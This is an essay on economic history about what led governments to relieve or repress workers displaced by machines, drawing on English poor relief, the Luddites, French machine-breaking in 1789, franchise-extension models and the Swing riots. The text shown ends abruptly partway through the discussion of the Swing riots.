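# What determined whether states redistributed to or repressed workers displaced by past technological change

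## Technological displacement and the ways states respond to it

Technological displacement is the loss of work or earnings when a machine or new process does a task with less labour. Hand spinners lost their trade this way in the late eighteenth century, handloom weavers in the early nineteenth, and dockers and farm labourers in the twentieth. Governments treated these people very differently. Some received money, while others ended up in prison for begging or in a workhouse, which gave food and shelter in return for confinement, discipline and usually labour. Those who smashed machines could face soldiers and execution. Many got no official response. The type of machine explains little of this variation, because governments responded to similar machines with different policies.

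Artificial intelligence has revived interest in the question. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that the Industrial Revolution of roughly 1750 to 1850 may be the only precedent of comparable scale. Its machines replaced muscle and dexterity across the economy, as AI developers now hope to replace cognition. They add that only history lets us trace the whole process, from the arrival of a machine to the fate of the displaced workers' children, while data from the last fifty years stop partway through. The argument from scale matters only if AI does displace labour that widely, and some economic historians, Joel Mokyr among them, doubt that even the Industrial Revolution caused large and lasting unemployment. Schneider and Vipond also write mostly about jobs, wages and resistance, and much less about how governments compensated or punished workers.

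### What counts as displacement, and what does not

Economists have never agreed on a definition of technological unemployment. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, read 153 articles from leading economics journals and found that some authors count only a rise in the national unemployment rate, while others count any occupation that loses work. Evidence that one trade was ruined while another was hiring can therefore be used to argue either that technological unemployment exists or that it doesn't. Küsters and Schneider propose reserving the term for people who lose work to a new technique and do not immediately find another job.

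A study of politics needs a definition of displacement that is wider than unemployment. Swedish ironworkers displaced in the nineteenth century moved into occupations that paid about 10 percent less, according to *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution* (Bengtsson and Poignant, 2023). Such workers have lost something even if no unemployment figure includes them. According to Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, factory spinning first made handloom weavers prosperous from the 1780s by supplying them with plenty of cheap yarn, before the power loom brought them poverty.

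Hand spinning is the largest measured case of technological displacement. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that it employed 8 percent of Britain's population around 1770, about 700,000 people, nearly all of them women. The factories that replaced it employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. When a royal commission surveyed English and Welsh parishes in the early 1830s, 34 percent of the 1,563 that replied reported little or irregular work for women and another 14 percent reported none.

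People also lose their livelihoods to foreign competition, slumps in demand, plant closures and mergers, and, in England before about 1850, the enclosure of shared land into private farms. These causes are hard to separate in practice. In the grain counties of southern England around 1795, hand spinning was disappearing, real farm wages had fallen about 19 percent since the late 1760s, and some families had lost access to common land. Historians still disagree about how many labourers had held common rights.

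Evidence from these other causes, such as slumps, is still useful for understanding how states treat people who are out of work, because officials mostly did not sort the jobless by cause. An English relief officer cared whether an applicant was fit to work and belonged to the parish, more than why the work had disappeared.

The public's reaction to job losses from imports is a poor guide to its reaction to job losses from technology. In a 2018 survey, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020, *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*) showed several thousand Americans a mock newspaper story about a garment factory that was about to close. Only the stated cause varied: new technology, falling demand, bad management or a move abroad. A move abroad raised support for import barriers two to three times as much as technology or falling demand did. Support for payments to the workers hardly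 rose, except when the story blamed the managers. Wu (2023, *Restrict foreigners, not robots*) found that Americans worried about automation support measures against outgroups because they like the technology. Both studies measured public opinion, not government action.

Owners profit from the machines that displace workers and want the state to protect those machines, whereas no comparable group gains from a slump. Enclosure is a closer parallel because landowners gained from it directly.

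### Six responses

A government can restrict a new machine by banning it, refusing it a patent or taxing it. An English booklet of 1780 called for a tax on spinning machines because they replaced workers. A government can also pay transfers, such as unemployment insurance or severance money, without restricting the recipients' liberty. It can give relief under harsh conditions, requiring applicants to enter an institution or do set labour in order to eat. It can criminalise the jobless by making joblessness, begging or wandering an offence in itself. It can use force against protest, through troops, arrests and trials, or it can do nothing.

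Redistribution here means giving displaced workers money, goods or services at the expense of taxpayers or owners. Repression means using force, prosecution or confinement against them, whether for protesting or for being out of work. Restricting the use of new machines fits neither definition well, because it protects workers' earnings at the expense of owners and anyone who would have bought the cheaper goods, but the state itself gives the workers nothing.

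It can be hard to recognise when a state has done nothing about displaced workers, because they may still be able to get relief from a system that already existed. England had tax-funded relief long before it had spinning mills, so a spinner's family that ran out of money in 1795 could apply for it without Parliament having made any decision about spinners. A change in the terms or generosity of relief after displacement has begun is better evidence that the state was responding to it.

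A government's responses to poverty and to protest also need to be recorded separately, because it can relieve poverty while repressing protest. England did roughly this in the 1810s. Poor relief took about 2.6 percent of national income in 1813, close to its peak, and a year earlier Parliament had made it a capital offence to break a stocking frame, the knitting machine that the Luddites were attacking. Classifying that government as only redistributive or only repressive would be wrong. The relief money and the soldiers also went to different places. Relief spending in 1812 was 33 shillings per head in rural Sussex but under 11 in Nottinghamshire, where the Luddites started.

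### How parish relief worked in England

Much of the evidence comes from the Poor Law, the English system of local relief that Parliament set up in 1598 and 1601. According to Boyer's *English Poor Laws*, each parish, the basic unit of local government, had to support its own poor. Overseers levied a compulsory local property tax, the poor rate, and were supposed to put the able-bodied to work, apprentice poor children and give money to people too old or ill to earn. Most help was outdoor relief, aid to people living in their own homes, and only 8 percent of recipients were in workhouses in 1803. Practice varied widely from place to place, and *The Poor Laws*, a history of the system, calls it "haphazardly implemented".

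People could claim relief only in the parish where they had legal settlement. From 1662 a parish could remove newcomers who looked likely to need help, and until 1795 it could do so before they had asked for any. In the seventeenth century the recipients were mainly the old, widows and orphans. Working-age men joined them in large numbers later. In the south and east of England, the male share of recipients rose from about a third in 1760 to nearly two-thirds in 1820.

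That shift is hard to explain as a response to the spinning machine, because women had lost the work. The way officials calculated need may be part of the explanation. In years when food was expensive, magistrates across much of the south guaranteed the head of a household a minimum weekly income based on the price of bread and the size of the family. A wife's lost spinning income could then be recorded in the accounts as her husband's claim.

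Everyone whose property exceeded a minimum value paid the poor rate. Boyer divides the taxpayers of a typical rural parish into farmers who hired labourers and a second group of family farmers, shopkeepers and artisans who did not. The overseers, the local magistrates and the vestry, the parish's governing meeting, made the decisions about relief. Acts of 1782 and 1818 gave people who occupied more property more votes in the vestry, so the labour-hiring farmers dominated most rural vestries. Labourers on relief had little say in the vestry.

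Spending on poor relief rose from 1 percent of national income around 1750 to 2.7 percent in 1818–20, well above what continental countries spent. About 11 percent of the population received relief in 1802–03. The share was 23 percent in Sussex and 7 percent in Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry. In 1834 Parliament reorganised the system around less eligibility, the rule that a recipient must live worse than the poorest independent labourer.

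### Two cases that strain the definitions

Workhouses fed and punished the people who entered them, but much of their effect came from deterring others from entering. An act of 1723 allowed parishes to refuse relief to anyone who would not enter a workhouse, and Parliament meant it as a deterrent. In the 1870s the Charity Organisation Society, a private body that wanted less outdoor relief (aid to people living outside the workhouse), argued that most applicants would refuse to enter the workhouse and that taxes would fall as a result. Local authorities took its advice, and the number of people on outdoor relief fell by a third between 1871 and 1876.

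It seems best to classify the workhouse as both redistribution and repression, because it provided food and a bed but required people without work to accept confinement in return. It differed from criminalisation in that a person could refuse the workhouse and stay free, though hungry, whereas a convicted vagrant had no such choice. The share of relief recipients housed indoors roughly indicates how much a system relied on confinement. It rose from 8 percent in 1803 to 15 percent in 1841 and 35 percent in 1911, but by 1911 the Poor Law was also providing far more medical care, so the last figure does not measure harshness alone.

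When a government grants relief after crushing a revolt, its motive is hard to establish. Suppose it sends troops, imprisons the leaders and then raises payments in the same district. If each act is recorded separately, with a date and a list of the people it reached, the payments can be classified as redistribution and the troops as repression. But the government may have paid because the revolt frightened it, because the revolt drew attention to real hunger, or because bread was expensive that winter and it would have paid anyway. Distinguishing these explanations requires a similar district that stayed quiet, or papers in which officials gave their reasons.

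How a state appears to have responded also depends on the period studied. Real relief spending per head in England was higher in the year of the Swing riots, the farm labourers' rising of 1830–31, than in 1826, but by 1841 it had fallen by 43 percent. A study ending in 1831 could therefore report a concession, while one ending ten years later would find the opposite.

### The episodes, and why their causes are hard to establish

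The main episodes, in order of date:

- **1589:** William Lee invents the stocking frame, and Elizabeth I reputedly refuses him a patent for fear of making beggars of her subjects.
- **1770s to 1830s:** spinning machines destroy hand spinning in Britain.
- **1811–16:** the Luddites break textile machinery in the English Midlands and north.
- **1830–31:** the Swing rioters destroy threshing machines in southern England.
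- **1834:** Parliament passes the Poor Law Amendment Act.
- **1844:** handloom weavers revolt in Prussian Silesia.
- **1870s onwards:** American states pass laws against tramps.
- **1880s:** Imperial Germany introduces compulsory social insurance.
- **1911:** Britain adopts national unemployment insurance.
- **1940s to 1960s:** machines replace field labour in the American South.
- **1960s and 1970s:** shipping containers replace dockers' work.

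There are eleven entries, some of which are laws rather than displacements, and eight proposed causes: the state's interest in the machine, the threat of revolt, employers' need for labour, who voted and paid, blame, race, organisation and regime type. With so few cases, several quite different explanations can fit all of them.

The causes also tended to change together. In the years before 1834, relief spending had reached record levels, Thomas Malthus and other economists were attacking the Poor Law in print, and labourers had just rioted across the south. All three pushed the government towards an inquiry, so studying that decision alone cannot establish how much each one mattered.

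Comparisons within a country are of some help because they hold Parliament and national law constant, but they do not settle why relief varied. In 1802–03, Sussex spent about five times as much per head on relief as Lancashire under the same statutes. Most economic historians, including Boyer, attribute such gaps to the local economy, because seasonal grain farming left more men idle in winter. The historian Steven King attributes them to different "welfare cultures" among the poor and the officials who dealt with them. A comparison of England with Prussia will leave much more room for this disagreement than a comparison of fifteen counties with decent figures.

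A list of famous episodes probably exaggerates how often displaced workers rose up, and so how often fear of them could have moved a government. A riot produces trials, troop movements and newspaper reports, while a government that does nothing about a quiet loss leaves few records. The Luddites appear in most popular books on the future of work, as Schneider and Vipond observe, but the hand spinners, a far larger group, do not. Lack of violence cannot be the whole reason, since people attacked spinning machines in the 1770s. Schneider points instead to historians' habit of playing down women's work and to the absence of statistics.

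Statutes are also unreliable evidence because local officials did not always carry them out. Central orders in the 1840s restricted outdoor relief for the able-bodied, and historians still dispute how far local officials obeyed. Lynn Lees found that large numbers of working-age men were still applying for relief around 1850 in the three London parishes and six provincial towns she examined, and that most people who received relief got it at home.

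## Why governments stopped blocking machines and began protecting them

A state has an interest in a technology when it expects it to raise tax revenue, win export markets or strengthen its armed forces. In the sixteenth century few rulers expected labour-saving devices to do much of this, and a town council that banned one gave up little. In 1812 the British government sent thousands of soldiers into the textile districts to stop workers from breaking machines. A government that wants a machine has an obvious reason to use force against people who smash it, but it is less clear whether it has any reason to support the workers the machine displaces or to let them starve.

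### Guilds, town councils and some doubtful royal stories

In most European towns, a craftsman needed permission to work from a guild, an association of masters in his trade. Guilds also trained apprentices and insured their members, but Mokyr (1997) argues in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* that many eventually stopped techniques from changing. They fixed prices, so an inventor could not profit from a cheaper process by underselling rivals. They dictated how members made their products, so even a method that worked well could break the rules. They also made newcomers spend years learning the old methods, which Mokyr suspects did the most damage in the long run.

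In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr (1992) describes several cases of governments blocking machines. In 1561 a Nuremberg coppersmith improved the slide-rest lathe. The city council, influenced by the metal turners' guild, made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft, then threatened to imprison anyone who sold one. In 1772 Basel's master printers used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts. In England, Parliament outlawed the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth, in 1551, and Mokyr thinks the ban held until the last decades of the eighteenth century.

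Officials had a financial reason to help guilds block new techniques. The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues in *The Economics of Medieval and Early Modern Guilds* that guild members passed part of their monopoly profits to political elites, who enforced the guild's privileges in return. On her account, the authorities' revenue depended on the old technique. But a ruler who wanted the new product could overrule the guild. In the 1560s the Paris armourers, who held a monopoly on making defensive arms, stopped three coppersmiths from producing an improved helmet, until King Charles IX reversed the decision. S. R. Epstein defends guilds, crediting them with passing technical knowledge from one generation to the next. Mokyr replies that a guild could do this and still block anything new.

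The popular stories about monarchs are less reliable. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey repeats two of them in *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. In one, the emperor Vespasian refuses a machine for moving columns because he fears unemployment. That story comes from Suetonius, who wrote about forty years after Vespasian died and said the emperor paid the inventor well. In the other, King Sigismund of Poland issues an order in 1523 forbidding craftsmen to invent anything, but Frey does not say which trades it covered or whether anyone enforced it. Mokyr repeats a story that Tiberius had the inventor of unbreakable glass strangled, which Pliny the Elder doubted in the first century.

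The story that Elizabeth I refused to patent William Lee's stocking frame is also doubtful. *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024) cites the historian Negley Harte, according to whom the date of 1589 first appears in a book Robert Thoroton published in 1677. *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019) retells a fuller version from a later history of the trade, in which a disappointed romance drives Lee to invent the frame. The Science Museum Group's short biography, *William Lee*, accepts that Lee got no patent. But refusing a patent is not a ban, since it leaves everyone free to copy the machine, and knitters in London and Nottinghamshire soon used Lee's frames widely.

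### The Luddites

English law long protected textile workers, at least formally. Besides the gig-mill ban, Elizabethan statutes required apprenticeships, and a 1563 statute let magistrates set wages. Workers could petition officials to enforce these rules. If that failed, they threatened employers, went on strike or broke machines. Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, finds that in many cases, perhaps most, officials then made the employer give way.

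Parliament removed these protections. In 1799 and 1800 it passed the Combination Acts against trade unions. Between 1799 and 1802 the clothworkers of the West Country fought a major campaign against gig mills and shearing frames, which trimmed the raised nap. Workers and manufacturers lobbied hard over the old woollen statutes, and in 1809 Parliament repealed them, including the gig-mill ban. In 1814 it repealed the apprenticeship laws and ended magistrates' power to set wages.

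Luddism began in February 1811, between those two repeals. In the hosiery and lace districts around Nottingham, Leicester and Derby, bands of workers acted in the name of "Ned Ludd", supposedly an apprentice who had attacked a stocking frame with a hammer. Over the next year they made at least 100 attacks and destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames, a loss of £6,000 to £10,000. Woollen workers in Yorkshire followed in January 1812 and cotton weavers in Lancashire in April, and in both places armed crowds attacked factories. Horn puts the damage from all three outbreaks at perhaps £100,000. Smaller waves continued until early 1817.

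The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites in 1812. Horn compares this with the fewer than 10,000 men Wellington had when he began his campaign against Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal in 1808. The comparison is often repeated without the date, but by 1812 Wellington's army was far larger. Early in 1812 Parliament also made frame breaking a capital crime. Frey dates the death penalty for destroying machinery to 1769, but that law presumably did not cover stocking frames, since Parliament needed a new one. In April the defenders of a steam-loom factory at Middleton in Lancashire killed five people and wounded eighteen. A crowd of coal miners then returned and completed the attack.

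Britain hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813 and sent dozens more to Australia. Accounts differ widely on the totals. Horn takes these figures from George Rudé, a historian of riots and crowds, and calls Rudé's work a first approximation, so "more than thirty" is a rough estimate. It also does not separate people hanged for breaking machines from those hanged for robbery or murder during the same disturbances.

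Rudé also counted the deaths in more than twenty major riots and demonstrations between 1736 and 1848. English crowds killed at most a dozen people, while courts hanged 118 and soldiers killed 630. Many of these crowds were not protesting against machines, including those in the anti-Catholic Gordon Riots of 1780 and at Peterloo in 1819, when cavalry charged a meeting for parliamentary reform in Manchester. British governments of this period used lethal force against many kinds of crowds, so the hangings of 1812 and 1813 are weak evidence that ministers valued machinery in particular. The repeal of 1809 is better evidence, because Parliament legalised the gig mill two years before the first Luddite attack and so cannot have done it to punish the Luddites.

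### The argument from rival states and mill owners

Frey and Mokyr give similar explanations for why Britain stopped blocking machines and began protecting them, and both start with the people a new machine harms. A weaver who loses work to a factory cannot stop other people from buying its cloth. Mokyr observes that markets make it hard to oppose a new machine, so the losers turn to guilds, courts, legislatures or violence. The winners may gain more than the losers lose, so they could in principle compensate them, but Mokyr thinks this rarely happened directly. Someone would have had to identify the losers, measure their losses without encouraging false claims, and collect the money from many winners.

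The losers also tend to organise more easily. Everyone who wears stockings gains a little from a cheaper pair, while a few thousand knitters in neighbouring villages may lose their living. A ruler who allowed the machine would win little support from the wearers and might face a riot by the knitters. Frey sees fear of unrest as the main reason governments before the eighteenth century so often sided with the old trades. In England, the Stuart monarchs blocked machines several times.

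Competition between states meant that governments had more to lose by blocking machines. If Britain had kept out a spinning machine that France allowed, British merchants would have lost customers abroad and the Treasury would have lost revenue. Mokyr traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1742 that independent neighbouring states linked by trade limit what any ruler can do. Something similar happened within England. West Country clothworkers resisted machines more successfully than most, and much of their industry went to Yorkshire.

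Finally, political influence in England shifted from the guilds to the owners of machines. Frey cites economic historians who hold that English guilds lost political strength as markets integrated, while Chinese guilds kept theirs throughout the nineteenth century and could still stop a steam cotton mill in Shanghai in the 1870s. Adrian Randall, a historian of the woollen trade, finds that after Luddism the British state increasingly identified its interests with those of large manufacturers. Frey argues that the workers failed because they had no comparable influence.

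Rivalry alone probably cannot explain the change. European states had competed for centuries while their towns restricted lathes and presses. Austria was under threat from its rivals in the early nineteenth century, yet Emperor Francis I blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology, according to FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review of Frey's book. In Britain, the potential gains from mechanization may have grown. A better lathe was worth little to Nuremberg's treasury, whereas cotton was becoming one of Britain's largest industries.

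The claim that pressure from manufacturers decided the repeals is plausible but hard to prove. Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own until 1832, and landowners dominated both houses, so mill owners had to lobby. Part of the elite and many small producers opposed them and wanted to keep the old protections. Politicians were also absorbing free-market economics in the same years. Showing that the manufacturers' pressure, rather than the new economics, decided the repeals would require a study of who voted for them and why.

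### Thompson's objection, and Ricardo's change of mind

The historian E. P. Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that the quarrel was over wages and custom more than machines. In his account, workers were defending a "moral economy", customary rules about pay and methods of work that magistrates had once helped to uphold. The Midlands outbreak fits this account well. The stocking frame was already around two hundred years old in 1811. The knitters objected, among other things, to "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wide knitted cloth, and their attacks won higher wages and briefly ended the practice. Luddites generally left alone machines they did not see as new or as a threat to jobs. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, likewise finds that the machine breakers of 1811 to 1830 mostly opposed the effects of machinery on labour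 and society rather than invention in general.

Yorkshire fits Thompson's argument less well, because the shearing frame did a skilled man's work with less labour. Workers there who defended custom were also resisting displacement.

If Thompson is right about the Midlands, Parliament could have protected the frames and also enforced a minimum wage, an option Frey and Mokyr mostly leave out. A wage floor for hand workers might have sped up mechanisation by making machines comparatively cheaper. Instead, Parliament took away the magistrates' power to set wages. It did not need to do this to promote machines, though low wages may have helped exports. Employers who wanted cheap labour as well as machines had good reason to ask for the change.

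In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), Acemoglu and Johnson draw on Thompson to explain who gained from mechanisation and to show that factory jobs were often worse, unhealthy and closely supervised. David Ricardo, an influential economist, at first believed that machinery would help workers but later changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the textile industry was the likely reason, because cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades while the industry boomed. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) goes further than the paper, stating as fact that Ricardo changed his position after seeing the weavers' decline firsthand.

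On their account, automation can raise wages if it also creates new tasks for workers or enough hiring in related industries, but even then wages are unlikely to rise if workers cannot push for a share of the gains. The laws of 1799 to 1814 therefore matter more than a history of machine breaking suggests. Parliament weakened workers' bargaining power by restricting unions and ending wage regulation just as the gains from machinery were arriving. Frey reports that output per worker grew 46 percent between 1770 and 1840, while real wages at the lower end stagnated or fell. The laws may not have caused much of that gap, because machines and child labour were pushing wages down anyway.

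Mokyr's doubts about lasting unemployment don't refute Acemoglu and Johnson, who are asking what happened to pay in one trade.

### France, where the government wanted machines and the crowd did not

France makes a good test because its government was also competing with Britain and also wanted machines. In the late 1780s it firmly supported mechanisation. A public Bureau of Encouragement in Rouen, the centre of the Norman textile trade, bought English machines, and English specialists came to introduce more. If rivalry and the state's interest in mechanisation were enough to make officials protect machines, French officials should have protected this equipment as British officials did.

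On 14 July 1789, the day Parisians stormed the Bastille, 200 to 300 woollen workers from the nearby town of Darnétal broke through a picket of royal troops, entered Rouen's manufacturing suburb, and smashed and burned English-style textile machines. By the end of October, crowds in the area had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, including nearly all those recently bought in Britain or built on the English model. The authorities fought back. Militiamen killed five rioters, officials placed cannon to cover the routes into the city, and six people were hanged for a riot in August. But much of the damage had already been done, and manufacturers could not count on the authorities to win the next time.

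Elsewhere local officials gave way. In the metalworking town of Saint-Étienne, Jacques Sauvade had spent six years setting up a water-powered workshop to stamp out tableware, buckles and locks. When a crowd of fork-makers gathered on 1 September 1789, he promised to delay the project and handed two essential cylinders to the mayor. The next day a crowd wrecked and burned the workshop anyway. Troops arrived too late, perhaps deliberately. After two years of asking for compensation, Sauvade received 1,500 of the 5,000 livres he had invested. He later moved the fork-making to eastern France.

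In Troyes, a textile city south-east of Paris, a crowd killed the mayor on 9 September. Placards had accused him of offences related to hoarding and of having "favored machines". The city's rulers banned mechanised spinning the next day, though the ban would put at least 800 people out of work. Several firms quietly dropped plans to buy machines of the type Richard Arkwright had developed in England. In 1791 hundreds of women spinners stopped another attempt to introduce spinning jennies. Substantial investment in machinery did not resume until the Consulate, Napoleon's government of 1799 to 1804.

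Horn concludes that this "threat from below" discouraged French manufacturers from mechanising in the decade when Britain pulled ahead. British owners behaved differently because they trusted the state. For example, after crowds wrecked James Hargreaves's spinning jennies in Lancashire in 1767 and 1769, he moved to Nottinghamshire, even though that county was also known for machine breaking. Hargreaves is only one case, however, and English machine breakers sometimes succeeded too. After an attack in Leicester in 1787, manufacturers there seem to have avoided mechanised spinning for a generation.

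Other historians doubt that the French crowd mattered so much. In a 1923 study, Charles Ballot denied that workers' hostility seriously obstructed machines in France, and Frank Manuel agreed in 1938. The authorities severely repressed the attacks of 1790 and 1791 and compensated owners under a decree of September 1791. After that, machine breaking almost disappeared until 1814. Horn's best evidence against Ballot and Manuel is a petition in which manufacturers from Troyes said riots had put them off investing. But the manufacturers were asking the National Assembly for money, and had good reason to blame something outside their control. Horn also accepts that war, poor transport and shortages of raw materials and skilled labour held French industry back under Napoleon. Fear of the crowd probably delayed machines in towns such as Troyes, but nobody knows how much of the national lag it explains.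 Mokyr, who, like Horn, thinks resistance succeeded more often in France, warns that the difference is hard to measure.

The French episodes still count against the simplest version of Frey and Mokyr's argument. Rivalry with Britain continued after 1789, and spinning machines kept their advantages, but the government could no longer control crowds by means it was willing to use, especially in towns where officials had to live among the rioters. Once Napoleon had restored that control, manufacturers began to invest again. So a state's interest in a machine seems to lead to protection only where the state can also keep order. *The Path Not Taken* (2012), a review of Horn's later book on French industrialisation, describes how machine breaking also drew the French state into directing industry, which put the country on a different path from England's.

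### Protecting the machine and feeding the displaced

The state's interest in machines explains fairly well the force that Britain used against people who broke them, and its repeal of laws that limited their use. It explains much less of what happened to people who lost their work but broke nothing, including most of Britain's hand spinners. These spinners were poor, but they were not stopping anyone from running a mill, so a government that wanted mills had no reason to send troops against them and no particular reason to support them.

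A government that wants a machine can pay those who lose from it to keep them quiet, or pay them nothing and keep taxes low. Mokyr suggests that modern welfare and farm-support systems serve partly to compensate and placate groups that economic change has hurt. In 1791, France compensated owners for their broken machines. After banning the spinning machine, officials in Troyes helped spinners without giving them relief, by supporting a shift into unmechanised work such as linen to keep people employed.

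In England, ministers sent the troops but parishes decided on relief, and displaced workers often lived far from the new mills. A Sussex parish that supported a spinner's family put out of work by the cotton industry's success got none of the mill owners' profits.

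## When the threat of revolt brought concessions and when it brought troops

A government that gains nothing by supporting displaced workers may still pay them if they can do it enough damage. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote mainly to avoid revolution. England between 1830 and 1832 is a good test of this idea for workers displaced by a machine. Farm labourers who were losing their winter work to threshing machines rioted across the country, and within two years Parliament had given more people the right to vote.

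### Repression, transfers and the vote

An elite that fears a revolt can repress it, make transfers large enough to keep the peace, or do nothing. The cost of repression includes soldiers, trials and lost output. If the elite's expected loss from a revolt, allowing for the chance that it fails, is smaller than the cost of either repression or transfers, its best course is to do nothing. That was probably the elite's position towards most of Britain's hand spinners. Otherwise, one would expect the elite to choose repression or transfers, whichever costs less.

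Acemoglu and Robinson's main point is that transfers can fail to prevent a revolt even when they are the elite's cheapest option. Revolts are hard to organise, so the poor can usually threaten one only for a short time, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war. The elite has an incentive to promise years of payments while the threat lasts and to stop paying once it passes. The poor know this, and may revolt while they still can. The right to vote is harder to take back than a payment, and once the poor are a majority of voters they can set taxes themselves. Giving them the vote can therefore be the only way to convince them that redistribution will continue.

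In an invented example, L is 60, R is 25 and lasting transfers would cost the elite 15. The elite would like to pay the 15, but the poor don't believe the payments will last, so the offer would not prevent a revolt. The elite must then choose between repression, which costs 25, and a concession that is hard to withdraw. If giving the poor the vote would cost the elite 20 in future taxes, it will extend the vote. If the vote would cost 40, it will send troops, even though both sides would have been better off with the transfers.

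How often the poor can threaten a revolt also matters. Suppose the elite can pay at most 20 in a year of unrest, pays nothing in quiet years, and needs to provide an average of 10 a year to prevent a revolt. If unrest comes one year in five, the poor can expect only 4 a year and will reject the offer. If it comes three years in four, they can expect 15 and will accept. A well-organised working class may therefore get payments without the vote, while a disorganised one that briefly frightens the government gets the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state without widening the franchise. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, which redistributed land around 1950 for fear of communism and became democracies much later. Land, however, is about as hard to take back as a vote, so farmers there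 had another reason to believe that the redistribution would last.

The line between payments and votes is less clear than the original paper implied, because people who expect to get the vote in the next crisis might accept a payment in this one. Acemoglu and Robinson amended the formal result in a 2018 correction published under the original title, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) continued the debate.

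The basic model of 2000 also leaves out repression. In that model, any revolt succeeds and the elite loses everything. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Democratization or Repression?* (1999) lets the elite use force, as does their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. In the 1999 model, the poor don't know how strong the government is. A small concession might lead them to think it is too weak to fight, and so encourage the revolt it was meant to prevent. Tocqueville thought Louis XVI made this mistake in 1789 when he called the Estates-General, an assembly of the French clergy, nobility and commoners. A government in this position may have to choose between force and full democracy. Force becomes more likely as inequality rises, because the rich would lose more under democracy.

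### The Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husk. Labourers did it by hand in winter, beating the crop with a flail, and could earn up to half of their winter income from it. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. A worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-powered machine and about ten times as much with a water-powered one. Women and boys could operate the machine, so it created no skilled jobs for the men it replaced.

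The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, peaked in November and had mostly ended by the following spring. They were named after "Captain Swing", the invented name signed on many threatening letters. Labourers burned hayricks and farm buildings, demanded higher wages, extorted money and food, and attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé's classic history of the riots lists 1,475 incidents, and later researchers have roughly doubled the count. A royal commission attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment and the rest to agitators or beer shops (Aidt and Franck, *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, 2015).

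Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to measure how far threshing machines were responsible for the riots. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, such as notices of farm sales, and added machines listed in official surveys of agriculture. They then compared the locations of machines and riots across 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

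This comparison alone doesn't show that machines caused riots. Large grain farms may have had both more machines and more discontented labourers. Farmers who feared a riot may also have chosen not to buy a machine, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and British farmers found wheat harder to grow on heavy clay, so parishes with a lot of clay had less reason to adopt the machines. If clay affected riots only through machines, this comparison works rather like an experiment. Parishes with more clay had similar occupations and population density to the others, and had seen about as much unrest before 1830. In 1830 they had fewer machines and fewer riots.

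### How large the effect was

The simple comparison, adjusted for other differences between parishes, gives 0.39 extra riots for each machine. Caprettini and Voth's soil method gives about 6.4. On average, parishes with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with none, and dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives about 6.4.

The figure of 6.4 riots per machine can't be right if taken literally. The parishes had about 600 recorded machines, which would imply around 3,800 riots, but the whole dataset contains only about 3,000.

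The most likely reason the soil estimate is too high is that most machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a published advertisement that mentioned one. If the records included one in nine machines everywhere, the true difference between clay and other parishes would be about 0.3 machines instead of 0.034, and each machine would account for about 0.7 riots. Caprettini and Voth give missing machines as one reason the simple estimate is too low, since many parishes they counted as having no machine must have had one.

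Soil may also have affected riots in other ways. Wheat districts, for example, perhaps had more men idle in winter whether or not farms used threshing machines. The method divides by a number as small as 0.034, so even a slight direct effect of soil would greatly inflate the estimate of riots per machine. The evidence that threshing machines caused riots is good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

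Caprettini and Voth's unemployment figures also need correcting. Their text gives winter unemployment as 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, but two groups with those averages can't produce the overall winter average of 12.8 percent that their table gives for 1834. The table also gives an average summer rate of 6.7 percent and an average gap between the seasons of 5.5 points, so the figures in the text are almost certainly the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. If so, unemployment rose sharply everywhere in winter, and by about two points more in places with machines.

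The same machine led to more rioting in some places than in others. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, presumably because labourers could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had often kept a cow or some sheep. Both comparisons rely on the simple estimates, because the soil method is too imprecise for half the parishes and the enclosure figures cover whole districts. Still, they suggest that the threat a government faces depends on what else displaced workers can live on.

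### Riots in a country with generous relief

In *Kill the machines* (2020), an American Economic Association article about this research, Voth argues that the more jobs technology destroys, the more a society needs welfare for the people who lose out, and that unrest becomes much more likely without it. The article concludes that in 1830, without a robust welfare system, "tensions were bound to erupt".

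But English poor relief was then the most generous in western Europe. The riots were concentrated in southern and eastern counties, many of which, like Sussex, spent heavily on relief. There were few in the north, where relief was lower.

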